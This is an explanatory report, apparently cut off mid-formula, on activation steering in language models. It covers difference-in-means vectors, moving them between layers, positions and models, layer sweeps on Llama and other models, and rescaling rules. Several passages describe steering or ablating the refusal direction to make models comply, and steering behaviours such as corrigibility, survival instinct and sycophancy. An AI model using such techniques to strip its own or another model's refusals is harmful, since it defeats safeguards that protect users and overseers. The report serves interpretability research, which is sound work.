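# Applying steering vectors at layers, positions and models other than their source

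## What a steering vector is and what it means to move one

Activation steering is a way to change what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state. This can make the text more cheerful, for example, or make the model refuse a request it would have answered. The researcher usually gets the vector from the model itself, by recording the internal state at one place in the network on two sets of texts and taking the difference. Researchers also add such vectors at other layers, at other points in the text and in other models, sometimes to avoid computing a new one and sometimes to find out whether two places in a network represent the same thing in the same way. The result depends on how the network carries its state from layer to layer.

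### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector that came in. Each computes a new vector and adds it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, token i enters layer l with the state xᵢ(l) and goes through two additions:

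yᵢ(l) = xᵢ(l) + attention(x₁(l), …, xᵢ(l))

xᵢ(l+1) = yᵢ(l) + MLP(yᵢ(l))

Layer l updates a token's vector x(l) to x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream itself does no computation. A layer reads it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding a result. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

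Vectors can only be added if they have the same width, so every layer of a model has to read and write vectors of one width. For this reason, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave all parts of their model outputs of 512 numbers. In GPT-2 XL the width is 1,600 at every layer, so it is always arithmetically possible to add a vector from layer 6 at layer 30.

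The formulas leave out normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum itself after each addition. Most later models normalise only the copy that a layer reads, which leaves the stream a plain sum. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as by far the more common design among leading models. When a layer reads a normalised copy, the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the activation already there. Activations tend to grow longer with depth, so the same vector changes a late layer's input less than an early layer's.

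### From examples to a vector

The most common recipe is the difference-in-means vector. Take a set D₊ of texts that have some property and a set D₋ of texts that lack it. Run the model on all of them, record the residual stream at one layer l and one token position i, average within each set and subtract:

v = (mean of xᵢ(l) over D₊) − (mean of xᵢ(l) over D₋)

Arditi and colleagues use 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to study refusal. As a toy example, suppose the stream is only two numbers wide. Two texts with the property give (5, 2) and (7, 6), so their mean is (6, 4). Two texts without it give (1, 0) and (3, 2), so their mean is (2, 1). The vector is the difference between the means, (4, 3), and its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

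Any two texts differ in many ways, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging over many samples cancels out the variation unrelated to the behaviour. This works only for variation that falls evenly on both sides, so if the harmful instructions also happen to be longer, the vector will include length. To guard against this, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They read the activations at the letter and average the differences, which is equivalent to subtracting the means. The method's forerunner, from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, uses a single pair,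 such as "Love" and "Hate", and so involves no averaging.

Difference-in-means is the main method to know for this report, but other methods apply principal component analysis to the differences, work on single attention heads, or search for a vector by gradient descent.

Researchers then use the vector in one of two ways. In additive steering they replace the activation x with

x + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the property and a negative one away from it. Practice varies on where in the text to do this: Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every token position, Panickssery and colleagues only at the positions after the user's prompt. Some researchers first divide v by its own length, which leaves α alone in charge of the size of the push. With v = (4, 3) and α = 2, the activation (5, 10) becomes (13, 16).

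The other way is directional ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding one. Write r̂ for the steering vector scaled to length 1. The operation is

x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a number, the amount of x that lies along r̂, and the formula subtracts that multiple of r̂ from x. In the toy case, r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). For x = (5, 10), the amount is 0.8·5 + 0.6·10 = 10, so the formula subtracts 10r̂ = (8, 6) and leaves (−3, 4), which has no component along r̂.

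Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablating it removes each activation's component along the vector, which may be zero. Ablation has no coefficient to tune and gives the same result for r̂ and −r̂. A vector moved for ablation therefore only has to lie along the right line, while adding it also requires choosing a sign and a size.

### What changes when the vector moves

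Every steering vector has a source layer, a source position and a source model. To compute one as a difference in means, a researcher must first choose all three. Arditi and colleagues compute one candidate vector for each combination of a layer and a token position between the user's instruction and the model's reply. With 32 layers and five such positions, that would make 160 vectors for the same property in the same model.

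To add the vector, the researcher must again choose a layer, a position and a model, called the injection layer, the injection position and the receiving model. Most papers make the same choices for injection as for extraction and then stop mentioning them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) is unusually explicit and uses separate symbols for the extraction and injection positions. Moving a vector means changing at least one of the layer, position and model between extraction and injection. By that definition, some standard practice already moves vectors. For example, Arditi and colleagues take a direction from one layer and ablate it at all layers.

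When only the layer changes, the coordinates (the numbers that make up the vector) stay the same. Each layer adds to the stream without re-encoding it, so whatever one layer writes into the seventh number, say, stays there for later layers to read until one of them changes it. But the network may use a direction differently at different layers. Each layer has its own weights, so a direction that strongly affects layer 12 may do nothing in layer 25. More generally, the network may represent the same feature differently at different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Their tuned lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers, corrects for this drift with a separately trained linear map (plus a constant) for each layer.

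A hypothetical example shows how drift can happen even though layers only add to the stream. Suppose layer 12 reads a direction u, which marks harmful requests, and in response writes a direction w, which leads to refusal. A difference-in-means vector from layer 8 will point along u. One from layer 20 will contain w, and may contain no u if a layer in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some parts of a network do clear the stream in this way. Adding u at layer 8 triggers refusal, but adding it at layer 20 does not, because layer 12 has already run. Adding w at layer 8 might still work if nothing disturbs it as it passes through later layers. So there is no reason to expect moving a vector to a later layer to work like moving one to an earlier layer.

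A change of position is milder in one respect, because the model uses the same weights at every position of a layer, so the coordinates and the components that read them stay the same. But the stream holds different information at different positions. At the last token of the prompt it holds whatever the model needs to begin its reply, while at an answer letter it holds, among other things, the identity of the letter. The position also determines which tokens the vector can affect. Attention only looks backwards, so a vector added at one token can affect only that token and later ones.

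Whether a steering vector's coordinates keep their meaning in another model depends on how the two models are related. A fine-tuned copy (a model trained further on new data) starts with its base model's weights, and so with the same coordinates. Further training can change what the copy does with a direction, but there is no particular reason for it to reorder the coordinates. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this expectation to test whether one model descends from another. The test pairs the internal units of the two models by similarity and checks whether unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

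A model trained from its own random start has its own coordinates. The simplest argument for this is that a model's outputs do not determine its coordinates. Suppose we rotate a model's residual stream. We apply a rotation R to the embeddings and to everything the layers write, and we change every matrix that reads the stream so that it undoes R first. Normalisation still works because, as *QuaRot* (2024) points out, it divides a vector by its length, which rotation does not change. (An older kind of normalisation also subtracts the average of the numbers, which singles out one direction, but models that use it can be rewritten in the simpler form.) The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input, but with different numbers inside. If the original's difference-in-means vector is v, the rotated model's is Rv. When R is a quarter turn, the toy vector (4, 3) becomes (−3,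 4), so a researcher who copies (4, 3) into the rotated model pushes its activations at a right angle to the correct direction.

The same argument explains why the layers of one model do share coordinates. *ARO* (2026) notes that the model's outputs stay the same only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix use the same rotation R.

It is a much stronger claim that two real models with different random starts differ only by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes this claim for small models, the largest with 70 million parameters. Models that differ in size or training data could also represent different properties, and no rotation would fix that. Their widths often differ too, and a vector of 1,600 numbers cannot be added to a stream that is 512 wide.

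### Two ways to tell whether the move worked

A researcher can usually compute a new vector from the same examples at the layer, position or model where a moved vector is applied. This new vector is the target's own vector, and both tests compare the moved vector with it.

The geometric test asks how close the two lie, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

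cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose the moved vector is (4, 3) and the target's own is (6, 8). The numerator is 4·6 + 3·8 = 48, the lengths are 5 and 10, and the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. It doesn't matter that one vector is twice as long as the other. If the target's own vector were (−6, 8), the cosine would be 0, a right angle, and if it were (−4, −3), the cosine would be −1, the opposite direction.

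A cosine of 0.3 can be far above chance in a wide stream, although it would be a poor match in two dimensions. In a stream of width d, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For GPT-2 XL the standard deviation is 0.025, so 0.3 is twelve standard deviations above the mean. This baseline assumes that no coordinate has much higher variance than the rest, but Belrose and colleagues note that transformer activations often have a few that do. Such coordinates can produce a high cosine by themselves. For example, (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) share only a large third number, and their cosine is 0.99. Even a good match should be expected to score below 1, because the target's own vector is estimated from a finite set of examples, and estimates from two halves of that set will not match perfectly.

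The functional test compares how much the moved vector and the target's own vector change behaviour, regardless of the angle between them. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 harmless requests without steering, 90 when a researcher adds the layer's own vector, and 50 with a vector from elsewhere. The layer's own vector adds 80 refusals and the moved vector adds 40, so the moved vector has half the effect. For a fair comparison, both vectors must be applied at comparable strength. The test also needs a control, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses random vectors of the same length for this.

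The test is uninformative when the target's own vector does not work. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, distinguish whether steering has any effect in a given setting from whether a vector built in one setting is useful in another. They move vectors between datasets and kinds of prompt, not between layers, but the same distinction applies to layers. If a layer's own vector barely changes the model's behaviour there, a moved vector that also does nothing has not failed to transfer, because there was little effect to reproduce.

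The cosine between a moved vector and the target's own vector may not predict the moved vector's effect. If the two vectors are equally long and their cosine is 0.5, the moved vector has a component along the target's own vector that is half as long as that vector, and the rest is perpendicular. If later layers responded only to the component along the target's own vector, and in proportion to it, the moved vector would have half the effect and doubling α would make up the difference. But later layers may well respond to the perpendicular component too, which is how the two tests can disagree.

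## Computing a vector at one layer and adding it at another

A researcher who wants to know where in a model a steering vector works best usually tries every layer. In a matched sweep, each layer receives the vector computed at that same layer. In a transfer sweep, the researcher computes one vector at one source layer and adds it at every layer in turn. Both are parts of a larger table, with a row for each source layer and a column for each injection layer. For a few layers of a 32-layer model it looks like this:

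| | Added at 5 | Added at 9 | Added at 13 | Added at 17 | Added at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From 5** | matched | | | | |
| **From 9** | | matched | | | |
| **From 13** | transfer | transfer | both | transfer | transfer |
| **From 17** | | | | matched | |
| **From 21** | | | | | matched |

In a table with a row for each source layer and a column for each layer where the vector is added, the matched sweep fills the diagonal and the transfer sweep from layer 13 fills one row. Together they fill 63 of the table's 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells.

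E(s, t) is the change in behaviour when a researcher adds the vector from layer s at layer t. If s and t are equal and vary together, both the vector and the layer where it is added change, so a weak result at layer 21 could be due to either. If s is fixed and t varies, only the layer where the vector is added changes. To judge whether the vector from layer 13 transferred to layer t, one has to compare E(13, t) with E(t, t), the effect of layer t's own vector. A small E(13, 21) is a failed transfer only if E(21, 21) is large.

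### The two sweeps on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues first ran both sweeps, using the chat versions of Llama 2. They built vectors for seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One of the corrigibility questions asks the model whether it consents to being changed to use more slang. One of its two prompts ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no".

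The matched sweep used 50 held-out questions per behaviour, added each layer's vector with a multiplier of 1 or −1, and recorded the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The best layer was much the same for all seven behaviours. In the 7-billion-parameter model (7B) it was layer 13 or one of its neighbours, and in the 13B model it was usually 14 or 15. The size of the effect around these layers varied considerably between behaviours. At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect, and adding it slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

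Steering at the first layers may do badly partly because the vectors computed there are poor. Panickssery and colleagues also plotted the activations on the answer letters in two dimensions. The points separate by letter, A from B, at every depth, but they separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way up. For refusal in the 7B model, this separation appears abruptly at layer 10. A vector from layer 5 therefore contains little of the behaviour, and if adding it at layer 5 has a weak effect, the cause could be the vector as much as the layer.

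The transfer sweep removes this problem by adding the layer-13 vector everywhere. It worked at other layers, and at some earlier ones it had a larger effect than at layer 13 itself. Combined with the matched sweep, this implies something that the paper does not spell out. If layer 13 is the peak of the matched sweep, then for such an earlier layer t

E(13, t) > E(13, 13) ≥ E(t, t)

and the moved vector beats the layer's own. The early layers are good places to add a vector and bad places to compute one. (The comparison uses one constant multiplier, and if the layer-13 vector is longer than the earlier layer's own, part of its advantage may be simple strength.)

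Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the direction is a general representation of the behaviour, not one specific to the layer it came from. A more modest reading of the results at earlier layers is that the residual stream may carry the layer-13 vector from layer 9, where it is added, to the later layers that respond to it. Layer 9 then need not represent the behaviour in that direction, or at all.

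### The drop near layer 17

When added at later layers, the layer-13 vector lost its effect steeply at around layer 17. This may be because the later layers represent the behaviour in a different direction. Panickssery and colleagues measured how the direction changes by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors from every pair of layers, and they show the result for myopic reward in both models. Vectors from nearby layers are similar, and those from distant layers are less so, but the similarity falls more slowly in the second half of the model. In a 32-layer network, the second half begins at about layer 16, so the effect disappears at roughly the depth where the direction starts to change more slowly.

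They suggest an explanation for the cosines, which is that the representation "converges" once the model has extracted the high-level information it needs, and stays more consistent afterwards. They suggest that the drop occurs because the model has by then used the information for further processing, so changing it no longer has the same result.

Convergence does not explain the drop and, if anything, makes it more puzzling, but it doesn't fully rule out a mismatch of direction. Layer 13 lies just before the stable half, so its vector could match all the later layers poorly even though those layers match each other well.

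The matched sweep is a better test because it adds each vector at the layer it came from, so there is no mismatch in direction. The effect still peaks around layer 13, which means late layers respond less even to their own vectors. Some of the effect lost at late layers therefore has nothing to do with moving the vector. How much the move explains depends on the ratio E(13, t)/E(t, t) at each late layer t, but Panickssery and colleagues discuss the two sweeps separately.

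The angle between a vector and a layer's own steering vector may not be a good predictor of whether the vector will work at that layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers of a model to improve its reasoning and got similar gains from most of them, even though the change an early layer's vector caused at later layers was nearly at a right angle to those layers' own vectors.

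The remaining explanation is that the model has already used the information by the late layers. If so, deleting the information there should have as little effect as adding to it. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested this on a model that takes images as well as text. Steering vectors added at the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers. Setting the residual stream to zero at all image tokens, one layer at a time, was catastrophic in the early layers but made almost no difference to the coherence of the text after layer 12. By then the model had moved what it needed from the image tokens to other positions.

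The parallel with Llama 2 is imperfect because the vision-language model does not produce its answer from the image tokens, so it can stop using them in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues add their vectors to Llama 2 at positions after the prompt, including the one from which it produces the answer letter, and the residual stream at that position matters up to the last layer. Information about the behaviour can be "used" there only in the sense that Llama 2 has turned it into something else.

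In a multiple-choice test, the model has plausibly converted its choice into a letter by the late layers. The sycophantic answer is A in some questions and B in others. Close to the output, a fixed vector can raise the score of A in every question or of B in every question, but it cannot raise whichever letter is the sycophantic one. A behaviour vector therefore has to act before the model converts its choice into a letter. If so, the late layers can still be steered, but not by a vector for a behaviour whose answer changes from question to question. Nobody has tested this directly on Llama 2, but it fits the later results below. A rival explanation is that activations grow with depth while the multiplier stays constant, so the same vector is smaller relative to the activations in late layers.

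### Best layers in later studies

Most later work repeats the matched sweep on other models. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 multiple-choice datasets, shuffling the answer letters so that neither A nor B consistently matched the behaviour. They measured the difference between the two answers' scores before conversion to probabilities, and defined steerability as the slope of this difference as the multiplier goes from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability peaked at layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat, as before, and at layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

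Tan and colleagues also checked whether some datasets barely responded to steering because the single best layer was wrong for them. They repeated the sweep on the worst datasets and found the same best layer for almost all of them, at least when each vector was added at the layer it was computed from.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found the peak at layer 15 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and at layer 29 in the 70B version. Their curves average over all the behaviours they tested, which include personality traits and power seeking. They compared layers only at strengths 1 and −1, a choice they call arbitrary.

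| Study | Model | Layers in model | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 14–15 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 80 | 30 | 0.38 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 40 | 21 | 0.53 |
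| Tan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B IT | 26 | 14 | 0.54 |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80 | 29 | 0.36 |

The steering effect peaks between about a third and a half of the way through the layers in the Llama models, and slightly past the middle in the Qwen and Gemma models. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that the effect on refusal peaks at about 0.4 of the depth in Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. The agreement on Llama 2 7B is fairly robust because the three studies add the vector at different tokens. Panickssery and colleagues add it after the prompt, Tan and colleagues at the last token only, and Ali and colleagues at every token. However, all three studies use questions with lettered answers, so the agreement could be due to the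 format as much as to the model.

Ali and colleagues also report that steering gets weaker as models grow. They fit the peak effect y to the number of parameters x, in billions, with

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for 7B, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. The decline is useful to know, but the formula is weak evidence for a general law because it fits three models with three adjustable constants. Such a curve can pass through almost any three points that fall quickly and then level off.

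None of these three later studies varies the source layer separately from the layer where the vector is added. Ali and colleagues state that each layer gets the vector obtained from that layer, and the formulas in the other two studies use one layer for both steps. The three studies therefore add same-layer results for more models, but they don't extend Panickssery and colleagues' measurements of adding one layer's vector at other layers.

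### Predicting the best layer

A sweep takes many runs, so several groups have tried to predict its result. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the matrix that turns the last layer's output into scores for the next token. Applying this matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer gives a provisional prediction, a technique known as the logit lens. Billa applies it to prompts with a known one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and defines

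A(l) = the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest score at layer l

The proposal is to steer at the layer where A is highest. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered 0 to 25, A is zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task Billa tried, then rises steeply between layers 18 and 24. This points to much later layers than the sweeps above did.

In the clearest demonstration, Billa computed the difference in mean activations between 20 prompts whose answer is Paris and 20 whose answer is London, and added it to the activations on the London prompts. Steering at layer 13, the middle of Gemma 2 2B, did not change the completions, but steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering at layer 8 also had no effect, while steering at layer 13 made the model call Paris the capital of England.

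Tan and colleagues found that layer 14 was best in the instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma model, so evidently no single layer of a model is best for everything. The form of the answer may explain the difference. A vector added near the output can raise the score of "Paris" because that token is the same in every prompt, but it can't do this for an answer letter that changes from question to question.

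Billa's refusal experiment supports the same conclusion. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which also has 16 layers, the effect on compliance was high from layer 8 through layer 15, the last layer. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so here too a late vector can act on the same words each time.

The reasoning behind the score is that reading out the stream is roughly linear. If C(h) stands for the scores that the output matrix gives to an activation h, then adding a vector d gives

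C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

and the vector works if C(d) is large for the wanted token. After the last layer this is nearly true, apart from the normalisation step. At layer 13 of 26 it leaves out half the network, because the remaining layers also respond to d and may amplify it, redirect it or cancel it. The score covers the direct route to the output and ignores the indirect one. That is reasonable for a one-word fact, and would miss a behaviour vector that works by changing what the later layers compute.

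Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between the predictor A and the steering effect ranges from 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of task. Both quantities rise with depth, which by itself produces a correlation. With depth held constant, the pooled correlation falls to 0.51, and the correlation for geography is no longer statistically significant.

Always steering at the second-to-last layer is simpler than Billa's rule and does nearly as well. It gets the full effect of the best layer in two of the five tasks, over 99% in a third, and 92% and 79% in the other two. Billa's rule gets at least 99.6% in all five, but only if it excludes the last layer. Otherwise, it selects the last layer for geography and gets 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

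Billa also tried two methods that are better at finding information in the middle layers, and both were worse at choosing where to steer. One was the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which corrects for changes in representation between layers. It picked the best layer for geography, but the layers it picked gave only 8% of the best effect for analogies and a negative effect for arithmetic. The other was a linear classifier, trained separately at each layer to pick out the prompts with the target answer. It was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. So the early layers hold information about the answer that a linear classifier can read, but they lack a direction that the rest of the network turns into that answer.

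The method needs a single correct token. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, object that sycophancy or corrigibility has no such token, and neither does a free-form answer. They go back to how well the two sets of examples separate, but use a graded measure in place of a classifier's accuracy. They project the training activations onto the line through the two means and compute

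d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projections for the two sets and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4.

To check this measure, Hundia and colleagues ran a matched sweep of layers 10 to 31 in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, for five of the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used. They tried five strengths at every layer, which took 110 runs per behaviour, and kept the best, so the sweep does not depend on one constant multiplier. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Picking the best of the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered 97%. With vectors built from free-form answers, the top three still recovered 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens the vector came from.

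Some predictions are much worse than the medians. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy is 0.36 without steering, 0.48 when steering at the layer with the highest d′ and 0.80 at the best layer, so the predicted layer achieves about a quarter of the possible gain. The sweep also leaves out the first ten layers, where a measure of separation would be most likely to mislead, judging by Billa's classifier.

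In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) dispute that separation is the right measure for choosing a layer. They tested a close relative of d′ on six personality-like traits. In Llama 3 8B, steering at the layer it chose raised the probability of the wanted answer from 77.6% to 79.7%, while a randomly chosen layer reached 80.0%. In Qwen 2.5 3B, steering at the layers it chose lowered the probability from 64.3% to 61.1%. Their own score is the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting the difference vectors of the individual pairs, so it is higher at layers where these vectors are widely spread. Choosing layers by this score gave 83.4% in the Llama model but only 64.9% in the Qwen model, where a variant that ignores the lengths of the difference vectors gave 71.8%.

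The conflict over separation may be due to steering strength. *TopoSteer* fixes the multiplier at 1, while Hundia and colleagues tune it at every layer. A layer whose examples separate cleanly but whose vector is short will look bad with the fixed multiplier and fine with a tuned one. A single best layer may also be the wrong target. *Where to Steer* (2026) instead trains a predictor that chooses a layer for each prompt.

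This work on prediction has the same gap as the sweeps, because Billa, Hundia and colleagues, and *TopoSteer* all add each vector only at the layer where it was computed. When Billa's layer-13 vector fails at layer 13, that layer might be a bad place to add a vector or a bad place to compute one. Adding the layer-22 vector at layer 13 would distinguish these explanations, and the transfer sweep on Llama 2 suggests it might well work.

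In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched over source layers, injection layers and strengths separately in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. But they wanted to know which texts and tokens make the best source, so they report only the best score in the grid for each kind of source. That score shows how well steering can work when both layers are chosen freely, but not whether the best source and injection layers were the same, or how quickly the effect weakened as the two layers got further apart.

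## How much to rescale a vector when the layer changes

Activation norms tend to grow with depth, so a constant steering coefficient has a weaker effect at later layers. A transfer sweep that doesn't correct for this will partly measure the activation norm at each layer.

### How activations grow with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual stream gets about 4.5% longer with every layer. This figure dates from 2023 and holds fairly steadily from layer 5 to layer 41, so the length doubles about every 16 layers. Moving a vector from layer 6 to layer 40 means crossing 34 layers, over which the activations grow by a factor of

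1.045³⁴ ≈ 4.5

Suppose the vector is a tenth as long as the activation at layer 6, a relative strength of 10%. At layer 40, where the activation is 4.5 times as long, the relative strength falls to about 2.2%. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it turns the activation by the arctangent of the relative strength, which is 5.7° at layer 6 and 1.3° at layer 40. The angle matters because a layer that reads a normalised copy of the activation receives its direction but not its length. To turn the activation by 5.7° at layer 40, the researcher has to multiply the coefficient by 4.5.

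The error has a larger effect when a vector moves from a later layer to an earlier one. Without rescaling, a vector with a relative strength of 10% at layer 40 has a relative strength of about 45% at layer 6, where it rotates an activation perpendicular to it by 24°.

The growth in GPT-2 XL seems to be built into the weights. The weights that determine what attention writes to the stream grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's output. The MLPs also write longer vectors at later layers when they receive random inputs of constant length, at least between layers 30 and 43.

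It is less clear why training produces such weights. One explanation is that normalisation makes it hard for a layer to erase anything. To cancel a vector v that an earlier layer wrote, a layer has to write −v at the length v has in the stream, but the normalised copy no longer contains that length. A layer can easily make v matter less by writing a slightly larger output, and if every layer does this, the stream grows exponentially. This is a guess, and in some models the stream gets shorter over the last two layers, which counts against it because it suggests that layers can cancel some of what is there.

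The 4.5% figure should not be used for other models. Growth in GPT-2 small, for example, is faster than exponential. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that activations also get longer with depth in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, but it doesn't give a rate per layer. Lengths also vary widely between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports typical lengths of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen 3.5 9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B, all at a layer a little before the middle. There is little reason to guess these lengths, since measuring them takes only a few ordinary runs of the model.

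### Four ways to set the strength

Researchers use four main rules to decide how much to scale a steering vector at each layer. The table shows each rule's effect in GPT-2 XL if the scaled vector at layer 6 has a relative strength of 10% and is perpendicular to the activation.

| Rule | Transfer sweep, at layer 40 | Matched sweep, at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural length times a constant | 2.2% | depends on the length of layer 40's own vector |
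| Unit length times a constant | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Fixed share of the activation's length | 10% | 10% |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | 5.7° turn | 5.7° turn |

**Natural length.** The simplest rule is to add αv with v exactly as the subtraction of means produced it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the relative strength at layer l as

η = |α| · m(l) / r(l)

where m(l) is the length of the vector and r(l) is the average length of the activations. In a matched sweep both lengths change from layer to layer. If they grew at the same rate, a constant α would be fair. But a difference-in-means vector also gets longer when the two sets of examples move further apart, so layers that represent the property clearly get a bigger push. A matched sweep with this rule measures how well the standard recipe works at each layer, and can't separate a responsive layer from a long vector. Panickssery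 and colleagues acknowledge that their constant multiplier may have skewed which layer came out best.

A transfer sweep keeps m constant, so the vector's relative strength falls wherever activations grow. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, it falls by only 16% over four layers, which is far too little to explain the steep drop in the layer-13 vector's effect near layer 17 in Llama 2. Llama 2's activations would have to grow much faster over those layers for this to be the main cause.

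Raj scales the vectors for seven behaviours to their average length within each layer, which partly corrects for natural length. This makes α comparable between behaviours but, as Raj points out, not between layers. Even so, Raj's search for the best layer first scans all layers at α = 1 and α = −1, then tries other coefficients only in a window of nine layers around the best layer from that scan. The scan could therefore eliminate a layer where α = 1 is a weak push. The search picked layers between 0.35 and 0.52 of the depth in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and between 0.63 and 0.70 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

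**Scaling v to unit length** changes nothing in a transfer sweep, because there is only one vector and α can absorb its length. In a matched sweep, it removes the advantage of layers with long vectors. But if the natural vectors lengthen with the stream, they make up for some of its growth, and scaling them to length 1 removes that compensation. The sweep then measures the response to a push of constant absolute size, so steering will tend to fail at late layers. The rule doesn't work between models, because the same length can have very different relative strengths. Going by the lengths that Sadeghi and Becker report, a vector of length 1 has a relative strength of 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.5% in Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.0025% in Gemma 3 12B.

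**A fixed share of the activation's length.** Sadeghi and Becker replace the activation h with

h + a‖h‖w

where w has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The relative strength is then a at every layer and every token, so a sweep measures how strongly each layer responds to a push of the same relative size.

Raj ran a test of this kind at seven depths, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through four models. At each depth, Raj added that depth's own vectors at a relative strength of 20%. Each run steered with one behaviour's vector and measured the effect on a different behaviour. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. This suggests that the peak near the middle in earlier sweeps is not just a result of late layers getting weaker pushes. The evidence is indirect because the test excludes the effect of each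 vector on its own behaviour.

A version of the rule that takes less compute uses one average length per layer for all tokens. The result depends heavily on which tokens are included in the average, because in Llama and Qwen models the first token of the prompt often has a far longer activation than the rest. Suppose a prompt has one activation of length 1,000 and 99 of length 10. The average length is 19.9, so a researcher who aims for a relative strength of 10% will steer the 99 ordinary tokens at about 20%.

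**Rotation.** The last rule turns the activation towards the steering vector and keeps its length. Let r be the activation's length, s the steering vector at length 1, and v the unit vector that is perpendicular to s and lies in the plane of s and the activation. The rotated activation is

r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

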